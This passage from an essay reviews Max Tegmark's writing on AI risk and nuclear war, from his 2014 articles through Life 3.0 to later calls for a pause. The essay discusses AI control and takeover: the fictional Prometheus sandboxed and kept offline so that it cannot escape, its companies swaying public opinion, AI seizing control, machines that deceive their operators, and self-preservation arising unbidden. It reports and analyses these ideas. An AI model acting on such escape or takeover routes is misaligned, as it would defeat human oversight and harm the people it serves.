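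Conn gave more room to disagreement in *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), an article on FLI's site about a symposium at a large machine-learning conference that December. Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, said he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Russell's argument about switching machines off implies that such an instinct could arise without anyone building it in. Ng again thought human-level AI too distant to spend his own time on, but was glad that others were studying the ethics. Conn concluded that researchers now disagreed more about when to start safety work than about whether to do it. That is a fair description of the panel, but the panelists' views on when to start ranged from immediately to after the next several breakthroughs.

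### A nuclear mini ice age

The institute did not soften its tone on nuclear weapons. In a HuffPost piece for Halloween 2015, Chita-Tegmark described how American ships harassed the Soviet submarine B-59 with small depth charges during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days and did not know whether war had begun. The captain decided to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the launch needed the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

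The post exaggerates an already frightening story by claiming that most of the world's nuclear weapons were over a hundred times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A hundred Hiroshima bombs would be about 1.5 megatons, but most American and Russian warheads are well under one megaton.

Tegmark's only known Huffington Post article from these two years came out in May 2016. It was part of a series on nuclear security that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) produced with the site. Former defence secretary William Perry, California governor Jerry Brown and several arms-control advocates also wrote for the series, which accompanied a campaign to persuade investors to drop companies that make nuclear weapons. According to the *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* (2016), the campaign had its first success in April, when the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that the city's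 $1 billion pension fund would drop such companies.

In *Climate Change for the Impatient* (Tegmark, 2016), he wrote that a war between the United States and Russia might cool the Earth's surface by an average of 7°C, more than the 5°C of the last ice age, and that about half the cooling would be gone after a decade. The figures came from climate models that Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues published in 2007. In these models, the drop in summer temperatures that Tegmark had described in the MIRI interview lasted for the first two summers. He expected most people on Earth to starve if farming collapsed.

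The effect depends on how high the smoke rises. Smoke from a small fire stays below the highest rain clouds, so rain soon washes it out. Burning cities can produce firestorms, which may carry smoke into the stratosphere, where there is no rain. The smoke there absorbs sunlight, warms, rises further and spreads around the globe, and it can block sunlight for years.

The 7°C figure assumes that a war would put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere. In 2019, Coupe and colleagues made the same assumption when they ran the same kind of war through newer climate models, and they again found a nuclear winter. Schiff lists their study in *Nuclear Winter Update*. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence about what that much smoke would do to the climate, but it is no evidence that a war would put that much into the stratosphere.

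Most of the doubt is about the smoke. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the science requested by the US Congress, found that researchers know little about how much material in a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise, or how much of it rain would remove on the way up. Old city fires may be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed. The committee also criticised studies that assume countries would fire all their weapons, and thought they were more likely to fire about half. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the advice at the launch was to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

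The committee ran no models and offered no figure to replace Tegmark's. It did not dismiss nuclear winter, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, described scientists as divided. The 7°C figure is best read as the result of a very large war with a great deal of smoke, not as a forecast for any war between the two countries. Tegmark had written "might" and named the amount of smoke as a question for research. His more modest claim, that nobody had a convincing case for treating the danger as negligible, holds up well in light of the review.

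Tegmark's arithmetic on the risk of accidental nuclear war was sounder. As he said, nobody knows the true annual risk of global nuclear war. If it stays at 1%, the chance of at least one war is 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% over three centuries. Seventy years without such a war is only weak evidence against a 1% annual risk, since the chance of avoiding war for that long would still be about even.

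Tegmark was less careful about the remedy when he wrote that halving the expected cooling is "as simple as halving nuclear arsenals". The National Academies note that once smoke is thick enough, more of it may block little extra light, so half as many weapons could produce well over half the cooling. The expected harm would still halve if smaller arsenals also made an accidental war less likely, but he did not make that argument.

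### The wisdom race

Tegmark had already made an argument about both AI and nuclear weapons that January in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016), an essay for Edge.org that he later drew on in *Life 3.0*. He described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. People used to develop a technology first and learn to manage it later. They invented fire before the fire extinguisher, and cars before seat belts and airbags.

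Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can apply the lesson. A car crash kills a few people, and the next car is safer. After a nuclear war or the loss of control of a superintelligence, people may not get another chance. Tegmark concluded that for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, people have to develop wisdom in advance and get things right the first time.

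The argument is sound but leaves out near misses. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended without a nuclear war, yet it led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications line within a year. AI may offer similar lessons if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones and do so first, but they may not. Operators can learn little about a system that can deceive them from one that is too weak to do so. Preparing in advance matters most for failures that give no small-scale warning, which are also the hardest to prepare for.

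Tegmark asked why people manage technology so badly when everyone would prefer to survive. He borrowed Tallinn's answer that incentives have led humanity into a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all changed together. For example, two countries might both be safer with fewer weapons, but neither will disarm first. Tegmark wanted the social sciences to help design better incentives, alongside the technical research that FLI was paying for.

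For AI, this seriously limits what the grants could achieve. Dietterich's cautious system would be of little use if it were slower than its rivals and companies that adopted it lost customers.

Tegmark wrote in May that many military analysts thought 300 to 1,000 nuclear weapons were enough for deterrence, while the United States and Russia had about 7,000 each. If the analysts were right, either country could have cut its arsenal alone and been just as safe, so fear of the other side would not explain why the arsenals stayed so large. Governments may not have believed the analysts, or they may have had domestic reasons for keeping the weapons. Tegmark does not say in the essay which explanation applies, though each would call for a different remedy.

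## The 2017 book Life 3.0 and the arguments it shares with the posts

Tegmark repeated the idea of the wisdom race and most of his 2014 arguments in *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Knopf published in August 2017. The book also discusses subjects that his short articles had hardly touched, such as how a superintelligence might come to power and what kind of world people might want afterwards.

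### Three stages of life

In *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an extract from the book in Scientific American, Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". He sorts living things by how much of themselves they can design. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is Life 1.0, because evolution has fixed both its body (its hardware) and its behaviour (its software). People are Life 2.0, because they can learn but cannot redesign their bodies much. Tegmark estimates that human DNA stores about a gigabyte and the brain's synapses about 100 terabytes, so a baby's genes could not hold the information it would need to be born speaking perfect English. People with pacemakers and artificial knees are perhaps Life 2.1. Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software.

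This definition requires no cells or metabolism, so a machine that builds its own successors counts as the next stage of life and not just as a tool. But meeting the definition doesn't imply that the machine would have aims of its own or replace humanity. A computer virus also meets it, because it keeps its complexity and copies itself.

### The Omega Team

The book begins with a story about the Omegas, a secret team inside a company, who build an AI called Prometheus. They make it extraordinarily good at programming AI systems because they accept I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which Tegmark (2017) quotes in full. Prometheus first earns $1 million a day doing small jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework. It then makes animated series, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months. Companies that the Omegas secretly own then sell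 its inventions, and their news channels gain the public's trust before starting to change people's opinions. Eventually, an alliance of these companies takes over the role of a world government.

The Omegas briefly consider the stock market, and some of them remember that the AI in *Transcendence* made its first millions there. The four scientists had used the same film to introduce their April 2014 article. *The Last Invention of Man*, the version of the story in Nautilus magazine, leaves out the reference.

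Much of the story is about containment. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet. When it writes transcription software, they run the software inside a simulated computer that takes in one audio file and outputs one text file, and they wipe the memory after each job. They also stay out of computer games, a hugely profitable market, because a game needs full access to the player's machine, which Prometheus might use to escape. They can be this cautious because they have no rival. In a close race, a company that gave up the games market would lose it to a competitor.

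Some of what the Omegas do with their power would have pleased Tegmark. They explain nuclear winter in films and documentaries, and governments start to shrink their nuclear arsenals. But nobody chose the Omegas, and hardly anyone knows they exist. At the end of the story, Tegmark asks readers whether something like it could happen and whether they would want it to.

### Twelve futures and an epilogue

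A later chapter describes twelve possible outcomes. In "Protector God", an AI looks after people while letting them feel in charge, and in "Zookeeper", an AI keeps a few people the way people keep zoo animals. "Descendants" develops the comparison with children from Tegmark's Edge answer, with people giving way to machines they regard as worthy heirs. People control a superintelligence in only one of the twelve, which Tegmark named "Enslaved God".

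The title of the epilogue, "The Tale of the FLI Team", matches that of the opening story. Tegmark describes leaving a robotics exhibition at London's Science Museum in tears, then tells how he and others founded the institute and organised its conferences. The second conference, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, produced 23 principles for AI. One called for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve themselves.

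The book mentions the April 2014 article. In the epilogue, Tegmark recalls Wilczek's suggestion, the newspapers' rejections and Arianna Huffington's email as part of the institute's history.

### The interview on HuffPost

When the book came out, HuffPost carried an interview with Tegmark by Ariel Conn, who had written some of the institute's earlier posts. "I'm optimistic that we can create a great future with AI," he told her, provided that people think things through in advance. According to Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, Conn introduced herself as being with the Future of Life Institute and Tegmark as its president, but MIT News listed her as "Ariel Conn of HuffPost". The contributor platform made it easy to mistake the institute's interview with its own president for press coverage.

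### Four arguments before and after

| Argument | Earlier wording | In the book or at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is physical | "no physical law precluding particles from being organized" (April 2014) | Life copies not matter but "information (made of bits)" |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines "could repeatedly improve their design even further" (April 2014) | The Omegas hope to "get this recursive self-improvement going" |
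| Control | "whether it can be controlled at all" (April 2014) | Prometheus might end up "seizing control of its own destiny" |
| Wisdom race | *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Edge.org, January 2016) | "the growing wisdom with which we manage it" (radio interview, August 2017) |

In 2014, Tegmark had said only that no law of physics forbids a machine more intelligent than a person. In the book he also tries to explain how matter can be intelligent, in a chapter on memory, computation and learning. Each of these can work in many materials. The same sum gives the same answer on an abacus, on a silicon chip or in someone's head, so the result depends on the pattern rather than the material. This explanation makes the argument much easier to follow, but it doesn't indicate when anyone will build such a machine.

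The story of Prometheus also fills a gap in the argument for an explosion. Prometheus finishes its first redesign in an hour, and the next three take an average of 80 minutes each. The redesigns are not getting quicker, yet the Omegas see progress speeding up, so each new version must bring a bigger improvement than the last. An explosion could happen this way too, but the story can't show whether real improvements would keep growing, because Tegmark decides how well each version performs. He is more cautious about progress in the physical world. Even with Prometheus directing the work, the Omegas need up to two years to produce much better computer hardware, because human engineers have to learn how to build it.

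The book's treatment of control is its clearest advance on the articles. Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) had treated who controls AI as a short-term problem and whether anyone can control it as a long-term one. In the book, both problems arise from the same machine, Prometheus. Tegmark first considers a totalitarian state run by whoever commands Prometheus, then a takeover by Prometheus itself. Impett notes that Tegmark insists it would escape human control sooner or later. Tegmark also discusses a slower transition with several competing powers, which his January 2014 article left out.

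Tegmark's argument about the wisdom race changed least. On the radio programme Science Friday, he again described a race between technology's growing power and people's wisdom in handling it, and said that winning this race was the way to "create a great future", according to MIT News.

The shared wording shows that Tegmark's views were stable, but not that the Huffington Post articles shaped the book, because he said much the same things elsewhere. The idea of a wisdom race came from Edge.org, and he told both Conn and The Guardian that, from his perspective as a physicist, intelligence is simply a kind of information processing by moving particles. The closest verbal match is in Hawking's endorsement, which the publisher prints with the book. In it, Hawking repeats almost word for word the last sentence of the April 2014 article he co-wrote, including the phrase "not only scientists, industrialists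 and generals", which is missing from The Independent's version.

### Competence, myths and a future worth wanting

The 2014 articles listed what a superhuman machine might do to people, but not why it would. In Life 3.0, Tegmark argues that the danger comes from competence combined with goals that differ from ours, not from malice. He had already made this argument on Edge.org with the example of the dam and the anthill, and it draws heavily on Russell. The physics argument makes the point starker. Tegmark writes that humans are "a historical accident", not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. A machine with a precisely defined goal could therefore probably do better by using our atoms and our land for something else.

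He sets this out again in a list of common myths, a version of which also appeared on FLI's website. He argues that people should worry about AI becoming competent with the wrong goals, rather than turning evil or becoming conscious. A superintelligence would need only an internet connection, not the robot body that people picture. He counters the myth that machines cannot have goals with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the sense that matters because it steers towards a target. He also argues that machines could control people, just as people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

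The list is a good answer to Etzioni and Lanier, except for one item. Tegmark also called it a myth that superintelligence is "just years away", and wrote that it was at least decades away but that making it safe might take that long. Elsewhere in the book he was less definite. TimesLIVE's review, *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017), called him agnostic about timing and summarised his case as being that even a small chance of a catastrophe soon is worth thinking about now. This is the same argument he made in January 2014, without the reference to 1% of GDP.

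The demand for positive visions was a larger change. In 2014, the four scientists mentioned an end to war, disease and poverty in a sentence, then moved on to the risks. In 2017, Tegmark wanted readers to describe the future they hoped for so that, as Reading the Markets' *Tegmark, Life 3.0* (2017) quotes him, "we can find shared goals to plan and work for". This is sensible advice, since people who agree only on what they fear have little reason to cooperate once the fear fades. But it is hard to follow. The twelve futures include both a libertarian utopia and an egalitarian one, and most people who want one will not want the other. Agreeing on a goal also wouldn't remove the incentive to race, which Tegmark had discussed in his 2016 essay.

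### "Out-inventing human researchers"

The four scientists had imagined AI "out-inventing human researchers", and in mathematics this has started to happen. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stressed that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude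 for months. One person with a machine had outdone everyone else who had tried, which fits Tegmark's January 2014 worry about "whoever or whatever" controls the technology better than it fits the idea of a machine that needs nobody. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, whereas nobody has a similar test for a plan to manipulate a head of government, another item on the scientists' list. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the result matters most as evidence for Good's feedback loop.

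### From research money to a prohibition

In January 2014, Tegmark asked for money to study AI risk, and in 2015 FLI distributed some. Neither step required anyone to stop building AI. In March 2023, Tegmark signed an FLI open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. No major developer paused. In October 2025, Tegmark backed another FLI statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

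Tegmark's aim had stayed the same despite this apparent reversal, but his estimate of the time available had shrunk. If superintelligence is forty years away and making it safe takes thirty, money for research may be enough. If it is five years away, researchers will probably not finish the work in time even with generous funding, and the remaining option is to delay superintelligence. In June 2025, he said that "we're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025).

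A ban on superintelligence may only change who builds it first if one country ignores the ban, whereas research money does some good even if only one country provides it. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as superintelligence before it exists, and then check what goes on in other countries' data centres. Tegmark knew how badly a ban could go, and in two of the book's twelve futures people deliberately stop AI research. In "1984", a surveillance state enforces the ban, and in "Reversion", people give up modern technology altogether. The 2025 statement calls for something much narrower than either, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce it.

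In an interview with the physicist Brian Keating, which InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reported in October, Tegmark said that people should think of superintelligence as a new species. He defined a species as something that can keep its complexity and copy itself, which is almost exactly his 2017 definition of life. He also used the example of ants again, this time as creatures that people destroy when they get in the way. He asked why humans should agree to superintelligence if they would no longer be in charge afterwards.

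Tegmark still blamed the race more than the people in it. Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), published on 31 October, describes Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in its headline as prisoners of the same race, and reports Tegmark's warning that AI could escape human control without shared rules. This is the bad Nash equilibrium from his 2016 essay, applied here to Musk and Altman.

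Some leaders of AI companies now say similar things. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A week later Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, though he also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. On the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on development and said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause at every laboratory.
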